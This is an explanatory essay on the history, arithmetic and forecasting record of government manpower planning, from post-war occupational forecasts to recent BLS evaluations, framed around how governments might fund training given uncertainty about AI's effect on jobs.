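# What past manpower planning teaches governments about AI and jobs

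## What manpower planning is and why governments adopted it

Governments in late 2026 have to decide which courses to pay for without knowing which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will have changed by the time the students finish. A student who began a four-year degree this autumn will be looking for work in 2030, but the course needs money, teachers and laboratories now. *State Solidifies Its Investment in UConn Engineering AI Programs* (Galvin, 2026) reports that Connecticut is putting state money into AI engineering programmes at its public university, and includes a forecast that AI and big data will be the fastest-growing skill area through 2030. On a smaller scale, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026) announced over £800,000 for four training projects in the English town of Barnsley.

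Governments cannot yet tell from the evidence on AI and jobs which courses to fund. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) reviews the British studies. Some found sharp falls in entry-level jobs in the sectors most exposed to AI, including graduate roles in graphic design. Others found similar falls in less exposed sectors and in jobs that need no degree, which points to the wider economy and the aftermath of Covid as causes. Students are uncertain too. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists uncertainty about AI in technology fields among the reasons American enrolment is changing.

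From the 1950s on, many governments forecast how many engineers, teachers, nurses and technicians their economies would need ten or more years ahead, and tried to make schools and universities train that many. This was usually called manpower planning.

### Forecasting jobs, setting places and assigning people

Planners in the 1950s and 1960s used "manpower planning" to mean attempts to balance the labour supplied by the education system with the labour that production demanded, according to Hughes (1994) in *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries*. Other writers used the term more broadly. Stager and Meltz, two economists at the University of Toronto, found no generally accepted definition and noted that the broader ones included the quality of training and the testing of competence. In *Manpower planning and research*, Slater (1980) considered the term itself ambiguous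 and included stocktaking, forecasting, policy making and implementation in the activity.

Much of the confusion comes from running together three activities that need very different powers.

Forecasting jobs means estimating how many people will work in each occupation at some future date, without requiring anyone to act on the estimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), for example, has published such forecasts for decades, and students, colleges and employers are free to ignore them.

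Setting training places means deciding how many people may enter each course. A ministry can base the number on a forecast, as manpower planning in the narrow sense did. It can also skip the forecast and offer a place to every qualified applicant who wants one, which planners call meeting the social demand for education.

Assigning newly trained people to jobs, as the Soviet Union did with its graduates, goes much further. Article 12 of West Germany's constitution rules this out by giving all Germans the right to choose their profession, workplace and place of education freely. German critics argued that even strictly matching education places to forecasts was incompatible with that freedom.

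The distinction matters for judging the record because a bad forecast does more harm when a government acts on it. On its own, it may mislead a few careers advisers, but once a ministry uses it to set the number of college places, colleges spend years training too many or too few people.

### One occupation as an example

Electricians are a current example that shows what the remaining terms mean. The UK government's *Clean energy jobs boom to bring thousands of new jobs* (October 2025) put the expected number of clean-energy jobs at 860,000 by 2030, double the 2023 level, and listed electricians among 31 priority occupations. The technical annex to the government's *Clean energy jobs plan* (2025) calls the method used for these estimates "experimental".

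An occupation, such as electrician, is a kind of job that people recognise by its tasks. A skill is something a particular person can do, such as tracing a fault in a circuit. A qualification, such as the certificate at the end of an apprenticeship, is evidence that its holder completed the training. The three often don't go together. A handy amateur has some of an electrician's skill but no certificate, and a certified electrician may spend the week selling heat pumps. Forecasters nonetheless count occupations, mainly because censuses and surveys record them. Hughes (1993), in *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*, concedes that occupation is "an imperfect proxy for skill".

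That imperfection is a bigger problem when technology changes the work inside a job. The House of Lords Library cites a study by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI were beginning to require leadership and strategic thinking, skills that employers used to expect of senior staff. Colleges could therefore teach the wrong skills even if a forecast got the number of such jobs right.

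The training lag is the time between deciding to train someone and that person starting work in the occupation. An electrician's apprenticeship takes around four years, according to Energy UK, the energy industry's trade association. The lag is longer if a college must first find money and instructors.

Replacement demand is the number of openings that arise because workers retire or leave an occupation, not because the number of jobs grows. Suppose a region has 1,000 electricians and expects to need 1,100 in five years. Growth accounts for 100 openings. If 30 electricians retire or change trade each year, replacement demand adds 150 more, for a total of 250. Forecasters then subtract the people who will return to the trade after a break. If 40 return, the region needs 210 newly trained electricians.

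In this invented but ordinary case, more than half the openings have nothing to do with growth, so an occupation can shrink and still need trainees. If the region expected only 950 electricians in five years, it would still have 100 openings to fill. Planners can also change the total only through the next two intakes, because an apprentice who starts this autumn qualifies in the fourth year and one who starts next autumn qualifies in the fifth. Everyone who will qualify sooner is already in training.

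### From war work to education policy

Occupational forecasting began during the Second World War, when the British civil authorities had to specify what kinds of labour the war industries and the armed forces would need. Hughes recounts that this work led to techniques for analysing how many workers leave their jobs and at what rate, which government departments and private firms went on to use in peacetime. Post-war reforms of health and education created a demand for forecasts of nurses and teachers. In the United States, the early worry was finding jobs for returning veterans.

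During the 1950s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics developed a systematic method called the manpower requirements approach. It starts with a target or forecast for output and calculates how many workers each occupation will need and what education those workers will need. The bureau's 1963 projections covered 162 occupations in 124 industries and ran from 1960 to 1975. France estimated its manpower needs as part of its national economic plans. The First Plan (1947–50) gave only a total. The Fourth Plan (1962–65) divided the needs into seven occupational groups across 29 sectors, to check whether the country would have enough qualified workers to reach the plan's goals.

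By then economists had found a new reason for manpower planning. Towards the end of the 1950s, they saw structural unemployment in Canada, the United States, France and West Germany. Overall demand was strong, but people were out of work because their skills or location did not fit the vacancies. Economists feared lasting shortages of qualified people in science, education and health, alongside surpluses of poorly educated workers in farming and building. More public spending would not obviously help with this mismatch, but training promised to reduce both the shortages and the surpluses.

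Edward Denison, an American economist, supplied the other half of the argument in 1962 with a study in growth accounting, which divides a country's economic growth into the parts due to more workers, more capital, better education and so on. He found that highly educated workers contributed strongly to growth. Canadian economists applied the same analysis to Canada, where the results suggested that low qualifications were holding back growth, and in 1966 the country set up a Department of Manpower and Immigration. Denison's result supported more education in general, but governments that wanted to know how many people to train for each occupation, such as chemists or nurses, needed a forecast.

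In Italy, the argument for manpower planning started from automation. The historian of economics Stefano Spalletti, in *The Economics of Education in Italy (1960-1975)* (2008), traces it to a report that the engineer Gino Martinoli presented at a Milan conference in 1956. Martinoli argued that automation depended on qualified workers and that Italy's schools were too undeveloped to supply them. In November 1958 the government drew up a ten-year plan for schools, the first Italian political document to treat education explicitly as part of economic policy. A commission under Martinoli then forecast the country's need for qualified staff up to 1975 and warned that a shortage of graduates would slow development.

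By 1962 the ten-year plan had shrunk to three years of funding for schools, and in 1978 Martinoli admitted that the forecasts had been too high. Martinoli had seen early on that the exercise was weak because it assumed a tight link between what people study and the jobs they later hold. Martinoli's ideal was flexible training that would let people relearn throughout their working lives, which is hard to reconcile with a fifteen-year forecast of the graduates a country will need.

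Planners looked fifteen years ahead because school systems expand slowly. Many people in the 1960s thought a country might need ten to twenty years to build the educated workforce its economic targets required. Planners argued that the market would adjust more smoothly if forecasts guided the schools. They also worked in a period of steady growth, when many people believed that governments could fine-tune an economy. Hughes writes that, in education, this belief led people to expect forecasts accurate enough for planners to adjust the flow of graduates quickly to the demands of production. The OECD brought the approach to southern Europe through its Mediterranean Regional Project, which drew up education plans for six countries.

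### The change after 1973

Hughes divides the history of these forecasts at the 1973 oil crisis, when a steep rise in energy prices brought recessions back. First-generation forecasts, made from about 1950 to 1973, were meant to show education ministries how many people to train. Second-generation forecasts, which agencies developed from the mid-1970s, are meant to inform careers advice and labour market policy (training programmes, help with finding work and job creation).

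The oil shock was only part of the reason for the change, because manpower forecasting was already in doubt. Spalletti (2008), in *The History of Manpower Forecasting in Modelling Labour Market*, dates its "virtual failure" to the 1960s. Hollister's review of the Mediterranean project appeared in 1967, and in 1973 Ahamad and Blaug edited a collection of studies of forecasting in practice. These evaluations showed that it was hard to forecast accurately enough to match graduates to jobs, and that the links between education, training and occupation were far more complex than planners had assumed. The shock then made the French and West German forecasts for the 1970s very inaccurate. It also removed the motive for forecasting, because countries that had feared shortages now had more workers than jobs.

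The loss of faith was clearest in France. The group that prepared the occupational projections for the Seventh Plan (1976–80) included a critical appraisal of such projections and asked whether a country with surplus labour needed educational planning at all. The planning authorities then abandoned the idea that detailed recruitment forecasts could determine the best flow of students through the schools, and left occupational projections out of the Eighth Plan.

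Economists who preferred the rate-of-return method, which judges an education programme by the extra earnings it brings relative to its cost, saw very little need for occupational forecasts. But employers, unions and careers services kept asking for them, and forecasters offered more modest ones. According to Hughes, these now have two uses. Policy makers use them to follow trends in broad groups of occupations, generally 50 or fewer in the European systems. School leavers and their advisers use them for information on many specific jobs, about 500 in the United States and Canada. The Dutch forecasters rate the prospects for each occupation as poor, moderate, reasonable or good. Neugart et al. (2002) argue in *Employment outlooks* that such forecasts can make labour markets work better, provided that nobody reads them as manpower planning.

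Forecasters changed their claims about the calculation more than they changed the calculation. Most agencies in the early 1990s still used the framework of the 1950s, with better data and more expert judgement. Although forecasters were stressing that medium-term projections were more accurate than long-term ones, the forecast horizon grew in nearly every country with forecasts from both periods. France's went from three years to eight, and West Germany's from seven to more than twenty.

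A forecast meant as advice is also harder to judge as right or wrong. Canada's system, for example, projects the shortages and surpluses that would occur if nobody acted to prevent them. If people act on the forecast and fill a gap through training or immigration, the projected shortage doesn't occur, even though the forecast was useful.

### Why European governments handed the work to institutes

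After the oil crisis, most western European governments stopped making occupational forecasts themselves and paid research organisations to do it. The Dutch education ministry commissioned a research centre at Maastricht. The French planning office commissioned a private forecasting firm and used the results as background. It printed only the totals for the whole labour market in the national plan and left the firm to publish the rest. In West Germany, the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency remained legally responsible for the subject but commissioned the projections from outside. It also replaced ordinary occupations with broad "branches of activity" such as writing, calculating and programming.

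The United States and Canada kept the work inside government. Hughes suggests the difference lay in what the public expected. North American governments traditionally left the labour market alone, so a department could publish a detailed forecast without anyone expecting it to act. In western Europe, where governments intervened more, an official forecast of too many teachers or too few engineers had political consequences for the government. After the oil crises made official forecasts look bad, ministers there had good reason to leave later forecasts to others.

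Hughes offers this only as a possible explanation, and it fits Britain poorly. The British government had never taken responsibility for comprehensive occupational forecasts, so it had little to hand over. The University of Warwick institute that became the main British forecaster grew out of a unit funded by the engineering industry's training board. The explanation fits France much better, since the French planning office had published such forecasts and then withdrew from them.

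Britain has recently moved the other way. Ministers published the 2025 clean-energy forecast under the government's own name, together with a plan to train the workers. It is the first of a series. FE Week, a newspaper for the further education sector, reports that civil servants are to write a jobs plan for each of the government's priority sectors, with actions to meet the forecast demand.

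## How a manpower forecast is calculated and what it assumes

A forecaster who uses the manpower requirements approach gets from total output to the number of workers by multiplying five quantities:

Demand = X · (Xi/X) · (Li/Xi) · (Lij/Li) · (Lijk/Lij)

X is output and L is the number of workers. The small letters i, j and k stand for industry, occupation and level of education. The table applies the formula to graduate engineers in one invented industry, today and in ten years.

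| Factor | What it measures | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Total output of the economy | £500 billion | £672 billion |
| Xi/X | The industry's share of that output | 4% | 5.33% |
| Li/Xi | Workers per £1 million of the industry's output | 10 | 7.44 |
| Lij/Li | Engineers as a share of the industry's workers (the occupational coefficient) | 5% | 5% |
| Lijk/Lij | Share of those engineers who have degrees | 70% | 70% |
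| Demand | Graduate engineers in the industry | 7,000 | 9,300 |

Today the industry produces 4% of £500 billion, or £20 billion. At 10 workers per £1 million of output, it employs 200,000 people. Of these, 10,000 (5%) are engineers, and 7,000 of the engineers have degrees. To get the national figure, a forecaster repeats the calculation for every industry and adds the results.

When applied to today's figures, the formula cannot be wrong, because everything cancels except Lijk, the number of graduate engineers the industry employs. All the uncertainty is in the last column, where the forecaster has to estimate five numbers that nobody knows yet.

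### Where the five numbers come from

Total output can be a result of the forecast or its starting point. American forecasters at first projected the labour force, made assumptions about unemployment and productivity, and calculated how much the country could produce. Hughes describes a change of emphasis in the early 1960s, when forecasters began to take output as given and calculate the workers it would require. A projected shortage of those workers implied that the government should act.

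To estimate each industry's share of workers, early forecasters mostly extended past trends. They projected the share of all workers outside farming, then each major industry's share of those non-farm workers. Agencies with a formal model of the economy could instead forecast each industry's output and divide it by expected labour productivity, correcting for changes in working hours.

Occupational coefficients come from a census table with a row for each occupation and a column for each industry. The simplest method is to keep the latest coefficients unchanged. Most agencies instead project the trend from past censuses forward and then adjust it by judgement, although in the early 1990s most OECD countries had only two or three censuses from which to estimate a trend. The Warwick forecasters in Britain also scaled their projected coefficients so that the occupational shares in each industry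 added up to 100%.

Other ways of getting the coefficients worked less well. Surveys of employers are simple, but each employer imagines a different future for the economy, and some answer more carefully than others. Poorer countries without good statistics sometimes borrowed coefficients from richer countries, assuming their own economies would come to resemble those of the richer countries. But a 1970 OECD study found that countries at the same level of development employed very different proportions of skilled workers.

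Early forecasters estimated the education each occupation would require by looking at the qualifications of people already in it and making assumptions about how the job would change. Hughes notes that this conversion is never automatic, because people enter many occupations with different levels of education.

### Supply, and how planners closed the gap

Forecasters estimate the future supply of each kind of worker separately:

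Supply = people in the category now + new entrants + returners − deaths and retirements ± moves between occupations

To estimate new entrants, forecasters multiply the number of young people who will finish a given level of education without going on to the next by the share who will look for work. Forecasters estimate withdrawals by age and sex, because qualifications differ between older and younger workers and between men and women. If they count people by education alone, they can ignore moves between occupations, since an engineer who becomes a manager still has the same degree.

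Suppose that 1,800 of the 7,000 graduate engineers will retire or leave over the ten years, 100 former engineers will return, and colleges will supply 3,000 new ones under present plans. Supply will then be 8,300 against a demand of 9,300. The first-generation planners took such a gap as the number of extra graduates the education system had to produce, which here is 1,000 engineers. If a degree takes four years, only the next seven intakes will graduate in time, so each would have to grow by about 140 students.

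When the gap between supply and demand looked implausibly large, planners usually revised an assumption. Overestimating productivity would have made their forecast of demand too low, and overestimating how many people would look for work would have made their forecast of supply too high. Revising assumptions was a sensible check for mistakes, but it also meant that the published gap depended partly on what planners had thought plausible beforehand.

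### How much depends on productivity

In the table, the industry's output grows 6% a year and its labour productivity 3% a year. The number of engineers it needs therefore grows by a factor of 1.06/1.03 each year, from 10,000 to about 13,300 engineers of all kinds after ten years.

If productivity grows 5% a year, the industry needs only about 11,000 engineers. Raising the assumed growth rate from 3% to 5% therefore cuts the number of extra engineers needed from about 3,300 to 1,000. At 10% a year the industry needs about 6,900, so it sheds engineers while its output rises by nearly 80%.

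The effect on the advice to colleges is even greater. With productivity growing at 5%, the industry needs about 7,700 graduate engineers, so the shortage of 1,000 becomes a surplus of 600, even though the supply of 8,300 and the output target are the same.

The forecast is so sensitive because demand depends on the gap between two growth rates, and a small error in either is a large error in the gap. Changes in the other factors also matter. For example, if engineers rose from 5% to 6% of the industry's workers, the forecast would rise from 13,300 engineers to 16,000. A forecaster allowing for AI would have to decide which factor it changes. AI that speeds up work throughout the industry raises labour productivity, while AI that does mainly engineers' work lowers the occupational coefficient for engineers.

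### The premises behind the arithmetic

The economist Herbert Parnes adapted the method for the OECD's Mediterranean project. In a 1962 passage that Hughes quotes, he acknowledged that manpower requirements differ from demand in the market sense. Requirements are the workers a country must have to reach its targets, and Parnes called the concept "more a technological than an economic one".

Treating the matter as technology lets a planner do the sum without knowing a single wage. It works only if four things are true.

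The forecast assumes **fixed coefficients**, meaning that an industry will need the same mix of occupations in future as now, or a mix that changes along a predictable trend. Parnes knew that employers could produce the same output with different mixes, but argued that, within limits, a given level of labour productivity determines the technology, and the technology determines the mix, at least in broad categories. The OECD's finding about countries at the same level of development counts against this argument.

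*Selecting an Optimal Set of Manpower Requirements When Skill Substitution Is Possible* (1972) argues that the pattern of jobs and education used to estimate the coefficients may reflect the supply of workers as well as the needs of industry. A country that has produced many graduates will have graduates in its offices, and a forecaster who extends that trend will conclude that office work requires a degree.

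A manpower forecast assumes that each occupation requires a set level of schooling, but employers change their requirements according to who is available. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020), a study of online job advertisements, found that employers asked for more education and experience during the Great Recession. The increases were larger in states and occupations where the number of available workers had grown more, and they appeared even when the same firm was advertising the same job title. To rule out the possibility that the jobs themselves had become harder, the study used the return of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added job seekers for reasons unrelated to employers' needs. The 2015 version of the study attributed roughly 30% of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010 to the larger number of job seekers. A forecaster who took the 2010 advertisements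 as a measure of what jobs need would have recommended too much education.

The manpower requirements approach assumes that employers cannot substitute one kind of worker for another, such as a technician for an engineer. In economists' terms, it assumes that the elasticity of substitution is zero. This elasticity is the percentage change in the ratio of two kinds of worker divided by the percentage change in their relative wages, ignoring the minus sign. If it is 1.5 and graduates' pay rises 10% relative to non-graduates', employers cut the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by about 15%.

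The forecast also assumes that workers and students don't respond to changes in pay. If they do, a shortage that raises wages will attract people into the occupation, and the projected gap will shrink even if planners do nothing.

### How easily employers substitute

Early estimates of the elasticity of substitution implied that educational planning was pointless. The American labour economist Richard Freeman reviewed them in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor and Elasticities of Supply of Educated Labor* (1982). Samuel Bowles compared countries in 1969 and estimated an elasticity of 202 between workers with some college education and those with eight to eleven years of school. George Psacharopoulos and Keith Hinchliffe estimated 1,000 for developed countries in 1972. At such values employers can swap one group for the other almost freely, so it hardly matters how many graduates a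 country trains. Many economists believed the estimates because graduates' relative pay had held up during the 1950s and 1960s even as their numbers grew.

In the 1970s graduates' relative pay fell across the developed world, and economists re-examined the early studies. Those studies had treated the number of graduates in each country as given, although graduates' pay also affects how many people choose to become graduates. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen reworked the same data to allow for this and got results between about 0.5 and 2. Freeman's own estimates, from changes over time in the United States, ranged from 1.0 to 2.6. The review settled on a range of 1 to 2.

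Forty years later, economists still disagree about the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor. In the working paper *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues collected 729 estimates from 76 studies. The estimates averaged 1.9, but the team concluded that the true figure for the United States was 0.6 to 0.9. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), reached the opposite conclusion, that selective publication had made skilled and unskilled workers look harder to substitute than they are. For developing countries, Behar's *The elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor in developing countries* (2023) found values at or just above 2, falling to 1.7–1.8 with Latin American data when the estimates allowed for gradual adjustment.

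None of these figures is near zero or 202. With an elasticity of 1.5, a country that trained 15% too few graduates relative to other workers would see graduates' relative pay rise by about 10%. That is a real cost, but the shortage would not bring industry to a halt, as a strict reading of the manpower requirements approach implies it would. Freeman thought planning could be worthwhile with elasticities of this size.

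These estimates compare broad groups, usually graduates and non-graduates. Because they are averages over millions of jobs, they are little help in judging whether a hospital could replace an anaesthetist with a nurse.

### Freeman's test of the fixed-coefficient model

Freeman had already asked how much the premises matter in practice. Freeman (1979), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970*, treated the manpower requirements calculation as one part of an ordinary model of supply and demand. In that model:

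Change in employment = (s · D + d · S) / (s + d)

D is the percentage change in an occupation's employment that the fixed-coefficient calculation predicts from the growth and decline of industries. S is any change in the number of people willing to do the job at a given wage, for example because more women are working. The letter d measures how strongly employers cut their demand when the wage rises, and s measures how strongly a higher wage increases the number of people willing to do the job.

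If S is zero, employment changes by s/(s + d) times the prediction, so the prediction is exactly right when that fraction equals one. This happens if employers don't respond to wages at all, which makes d zero. The method is usually justified by this assumption. It also happens if supply is infinitely elastic, meaning that any number of workers will come forward at the going wage. The wage then never moves, so employers have no reason to change their mix of workers, even if they would readily do so when wages changed.

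Between these extremes the model can still do fairly well. If s is 2.5 and d is 1, a 10% rise in predicted demand raises employment by 7% and wages by about 3%.

To test the model, Freeman took the 1960 occupational coefficients for 142 industries from American census data. He multiplied them by the number of people each industry employed in 1970 and compared the results with actual employment in 254 occupations. The Census Bureau had since expanded its list of occupations from 297 to 441, so he had to convert the new categories back into the old ones.

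The predictions accounted for 44% of the variation in employment growth between occupations, with larger occupations counting for more, and about 60% of the variation in changes in each occupation's share of all jobs. The model predicted the direction of change in that share correctly for 177 of the 254 occupations, or 70%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It was also more accurate than assuming that the 1960 shares would stay the same.

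Even when Freeman added wages or changes in supply to the better-fitting equations, the typical error for an occupation was more than 20% of its employment. He concluded that forecasters and policy makers should use the model cautiously.

Freeman's test was also easier than any real forecast, because it used actual employment in each industry in 1970, which a forecaster in 1960 would have had to guess. The engineer example shows how wrong that guess can be. Freeman's results measure only the error from holding the occupational coefficients fixed.

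A 10% rise in an occupation's relative pay went with a fall of roughly 4% to 9% in the number of workers employers wanted, which contradicts the premise of fixed coefficients. The model worked as well as it did because relative wages changed much less than employment. Across the 254 occupations, changes in employment varied three times as much as changes in pay, so employers had only a moderate incentive to alter their mix of occupations.

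Freeman's explanation is that workers moved easily between occupations. In his preferred estimates, supply was 2.5 times as responsive as demand. Between 1965 and 1970, nearly a third of workers changed their detailed occupation, and they were less likely to leave occupations with high or rising pay.

The fixed-coefficient model is accurate when workers move readily to wherever the jobs are, but then the government has less need to direct them. A forecast would be most useful when workers can't move easily, but it is less accurate then because wages change more and employers alter their mix of workers.

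Freeman also thought the supply half of the usual forecast was weaker than the demand half. Many forecasts projected a shortage, but a surplus developed, largely because forecasters extended past trends in supply and ignored how students and workers would react.

### How quickly labour markets adjust

A gap between the supply of workers and the demand for them can close without government planning. Unemployed workers can switch occupations, scarce workers' pay can rise until employers want fewer of them, more people can train, or employers can reorganise the work. Nearly all economists accept that these adjustments happen, but they disagree about how long the adjustments take, and so about whether governments need occupational forecasts.

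Neo-classical economists generally hold that wages adjust quickly, that substitution is fairly easy, and that governments have little need to forecast or intervene. Institutional and Keynesian economists hold that custom, collective bargaining and poor information keep wages from balancing supply and demand, so some occupations have shortages while others have surpluses.

The best evidence for quick adjustment comes from students and job changers. The 1982 review found that a 1% rise in a profession's relative pay typically raises the number of people entering it by less than 1% in the first year, but by 3% or 4% in the long run. Surveys of several thousand American students showed that they knew which fields paid best and how salaries had recently changed. Movement between occupations in the 1960s is also evidence of quick adjustment, as is how quickly employers raised their requirements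 after 2007.

Hughes sets out the case for slow adjustment, using European evidence from the 1980s. An index of how hard firms found it to recruit, based on the European Community's business surveys, rose from 2 in 1982 to 5 in 1986 and 9 in 1990. Unemployment in those years was 13.0 million, 15.6 million and 12.5 million. In Britain, Jonathan Haskel and Christopher Martin estimated that productivity would have grown by 5.4% a year between 1983 and 1986, instead of 4.7%, if skill shortages had not spread. Since the early 1970s, unemployment in most OECD countries had also risen for any given number of vacancies, which economists call an outward shift of the Beveridge curve.

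These figures show that shortages and high unemployment can exist together for years. They are weaker evidence that a lack of occupational skills was the obstacle, because vacancies also go unfilled when the unemployed live far from the jobs or when employers won't raise pay. Even if the market adjusts slowly, planning may not be faster. A forecast helps only if it identifies the right shortage early enough for colleges to respond.

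Specifying the occupation resolves much of the disagreement. Students respond strongly to pay, but qualified specialists rarely go back to college to change fields, so the total number of engineers or doctors changes slowly even when first-year enrolments jump. In some professions this delay produces cobweb cycles of shortage and surplus. The Brazilian economist Claudio de Moura Castro argued in 1991 that it makes little sense to guess the demand for plumbers or welders ten years ahead, because a country can train them quickly. But nuclear engineers, he said, take ten years to train, plus the time needed to set up the courses, so a country that waited for their salaries to rise before starting would be in trouble.

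### Judging courses by their rate of return

Economists who distrusted manpower forecasts mainly used the rate-of-return method to advise governments on which courses to pay for. The method grew out of the work of Gary Becker and others in the 1960s. It treats a course as an investment. The cost is the teaching plus the pay the student gives up while studying, and the benefit is the extra pay in every later year of work. The rate of return is the interest rate at which the discounted benefits equal the cost.

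If a one-year course costs a student £30,000 in fees and lost pay and raises take-home pay by £3,000 a year for forty years, the private rate of return is just under 10%. To calculate the social rate, an economist uses pay before tax and adds what the state spends to the cost. If the full cost is £45,000 and the gain before tax is £4,000 a year, the social return is about 8.6%. The government should fund the course if the social return is higher than the social discount rate, which is the return it requires on public money.

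The method doesn't require a forecast of how many engineers an industry will employ, and it allows for employers substituting one kind of worker for another. It also includes costs, which are missing from an estimate that the country needs 1,000 more engineers. But the data are usually too coarse. Hughes notes that most countries had earnings and cost figures only for very broad categories, such as secondary, vocational and higher education. Such figures could show a ministry that higher education paid well, but not whether to open a school of chemistry or of nursing.

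In its simple form, the rate-of-return method can't show how many places to fund, because it assumes that wages stay the same however many people train. If graduates earn 50% more than other workers and the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is 1.5, raising the ratio of graduates to non-graduates by 15% will cut that premium to about 35%. Manpower planners wrongly assume that employers can't substitute between the two groups at all, while anyone who applies today's rate of return to a large expansion wrongly assumes, in effect, that employers can do so without limit.

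The method also relies on past earnings, and complete records of lifetime pay exist only for people who left education decades ago. When economists reported high returns to primary schooling, critics pointed out that the figures came from generations in which far fewer people had been to school. The method avoids forecasting jobs but still has to assume that future pay will resemble past pay, and a new technology can make that assumption wrong by changing what a qualification is worth.

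Earnings also leave out external benefits, which go to people other than the worker and the employer. A nurse who contains an outbreak is not paid for the value of the infections prevented, so the measured return to nursing courses will be too low.

Screening has the opposite effect. Employers may pay graduates more because a degree identifies people who were already able and persistent before they enrolled, rather than because of anything they learned. Part of the £4,000 in the example would then reflect the student's existing ability. The course could still be a good investment for the student, who needs the certificate to get the job, but add much less to the country's output than we would expect from the 8.6%.

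## How accurate occupational forecasts have been

Researchers have compared many past occupational forecasts with the number of people that later censuses or surveys counted in each occupation. The forecasts were usually close for broad groups of occupations, but they were off by 10% to 23% on average for the detailed occupations that colleges train people for.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a forecaster expects a region to have 1,200 welders and 800 electricians, and a census later counts 1,000 of each. The forecast was 20% too high for welders and 20% too low for electricians. These errors average to zero, which would make the forecast look perfect. Evaluators therefore ignore the signs and average the sizes of the errors, which gives a mean absolute percentage error of 20%.

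If the evaluator instead groups welders and electricians as skilled trades, the forecast and the census count are both 2,000, and the error disappears. Colleges that followed the forecast would still have planned training for 200 too many welding jobs and 200 too few electricians' jobs.

Economists often call a set of forecasts accurate if the mean absolute percentage error is below 10%, or if at least half the forecasts are within 10% of the actual figure. Both standards are easier to meet than they sound, because they measure the error against the total number of jobs in an occupation, not the change in that number. If an occupation grows from 1,000 workers to 1,100 and the forecaster predicted no growth, the error is only 9%.

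The average also gives every occupation equal weight, so, as Hughes points out, a few very bad forecasts for tiny occupations can raise it considerably.

### The record from 1960 to 1992

Hughes collected 15 evaluations from four countries. Where evaluators had checked the same forecast at two levels of detail, the table shows both.

| Forecast | Detailed occupations | Average error | Broad groups | Average error |
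|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1960–75 | 76 | 21% | 9 | 6% |
| United States, 1970–80 | 64 | 22% | 9 | 7% |
| United States, 1980–90 | 131 | 21% | 8 | 9% |
| Canada, 1961–71 | – | – | 12 | 10% |
| Canada, 1967–75 | – | – | 12 | 12% |
| Canada, 1974–81 | – | – | 10 | 13% |
| Canada, 1986–92 | 79 | 12% | 20 | 7% |
| France, 1966–70 | 105 | 10% | 16 | 6% |
| France, 1971–75 | 40 | 12% | – | – |
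| Netherlands, 1987–92 | 73 | 23% | – | – |

The errors for some occupations were much larger than the averages. In the American forecast for 1960–75, errors for detailed occupations ranged from −43% to +136%, so the worst overestimate was more than twice the true figure. The BLS forecast for 1980–90 was off by more than 20% for 40% of the occupations. The Dutch errors for 1987–92 ranged from −75% to +138%, although that forecast covered only five years.

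An error of this size would be larger than the shortage most training plans are meant to fill. In the earlier example of graduate engineers, planners projected a demand of 9,300 and a shortage of 1,000. An error of 21% on 9,300 is nearly 2,000 engineers, about twice the projected shortage.

Hughes judged the forecasts for broad groups satisfactory. That is fair for the United States and France but too favorable to Canada. Canada's three earlier forecasts were off by 10% to 13% on average, even though each covered only 10 to 12 groups. The 1967–75 forecast failed both of the usual standards, with only 42% of its groups within 10% of the actual figure.

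Hughes compared the average error in each evaluation with the number of occupations it covered, to see how much the level of detail mattered. About half of the increase in error was associated with the number of occupations. In a straight line fitted to the figures in the table, error rises by about one percentage point for every ten extra occupations. The relationship is rough, with only 15 evaluations, and leaves a lot unexplained. For example, the French forecast for 1966–70 missed by 10% across 105 occupations, while the Dutch forecast for a similar period missed by 23% across 73.

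Forecasts tend to be more accurate for larger groups partly because errors for the occupations within them cancel out, as with the welders and electricians. Small occupations are also harder to measure, because a survey may find only a handful of people in them. A government deciding how many nurses to train therefore gains little from an accurate forecast for all health workers. It needs a forecast for nurses, which is likely to be less accurate.

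*Manpower forecasting and modelling replacement demand* (Willems, 1996) describes a similar conflict over the length of forecasts, which Ahamad and Blaug had raised in 1973. Education ministries need long forecasts because schools and colleges change slowly, but forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go. Hughes's figures don't clearly show this decline in accuracy. The fifteen-year American forecast was no worse than the two ten-year forecasts, and the five-year Dutch forecast was worse than all three.

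The Dutch case also shows why it is unwise to rely on a forecaster's early assessment of its own forecasts. In 1992 Hans Heijke of ROA, the Maastricht research centre that makes the Dutch forecasts, reported on them before the forecast period had ended. According to Hughes, Heijke found the centre's ratings of job prospects "strikingly accurate" and its employment figures apparently reasonable. The evaluation that gave the 23% error came out two years later. It concluded that ROA, which had calculated the occupational shares from economic variables, should also have included a simple trend. ROA's next forecasts relied more on recent trends.

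The accuracy of American forecasts did not improve noticeably over the three decades. Hughes saw some progress, because the average error stayed level while the number of occupations grew. One possible reason accuracy did not improve more is that the economy became more complex as fast as the methods got better.

### How recent American forecasts have done

The newest American results are in BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers the 2014–24 forecast. BLS correctly forecast whether an occupational group would grow or shrink 86% of the time. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so guessing that every group would grow would have been right 82% of the time.

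BLS was much less accurate about the amount of growth. It expected employment to rise 6.5% over the decade, but employment rose 12.9%. Its forecasts assume steady economic growth and full employment in the final year, and BLS attributes the difference to the recoveries after the Great Recession and the pandemic. It expected six of the major groups to grow more than 8.5%, but 14 did.

A better test is whether the forecast was more accurate than a simple rule. For occupations, BLS uses the rule that each one keeps its 2014 share of all jobs. The official forecast was more accurate than this rule for 475 of 820 detailed occupations (58%) and for 13 of the 22 major groups.

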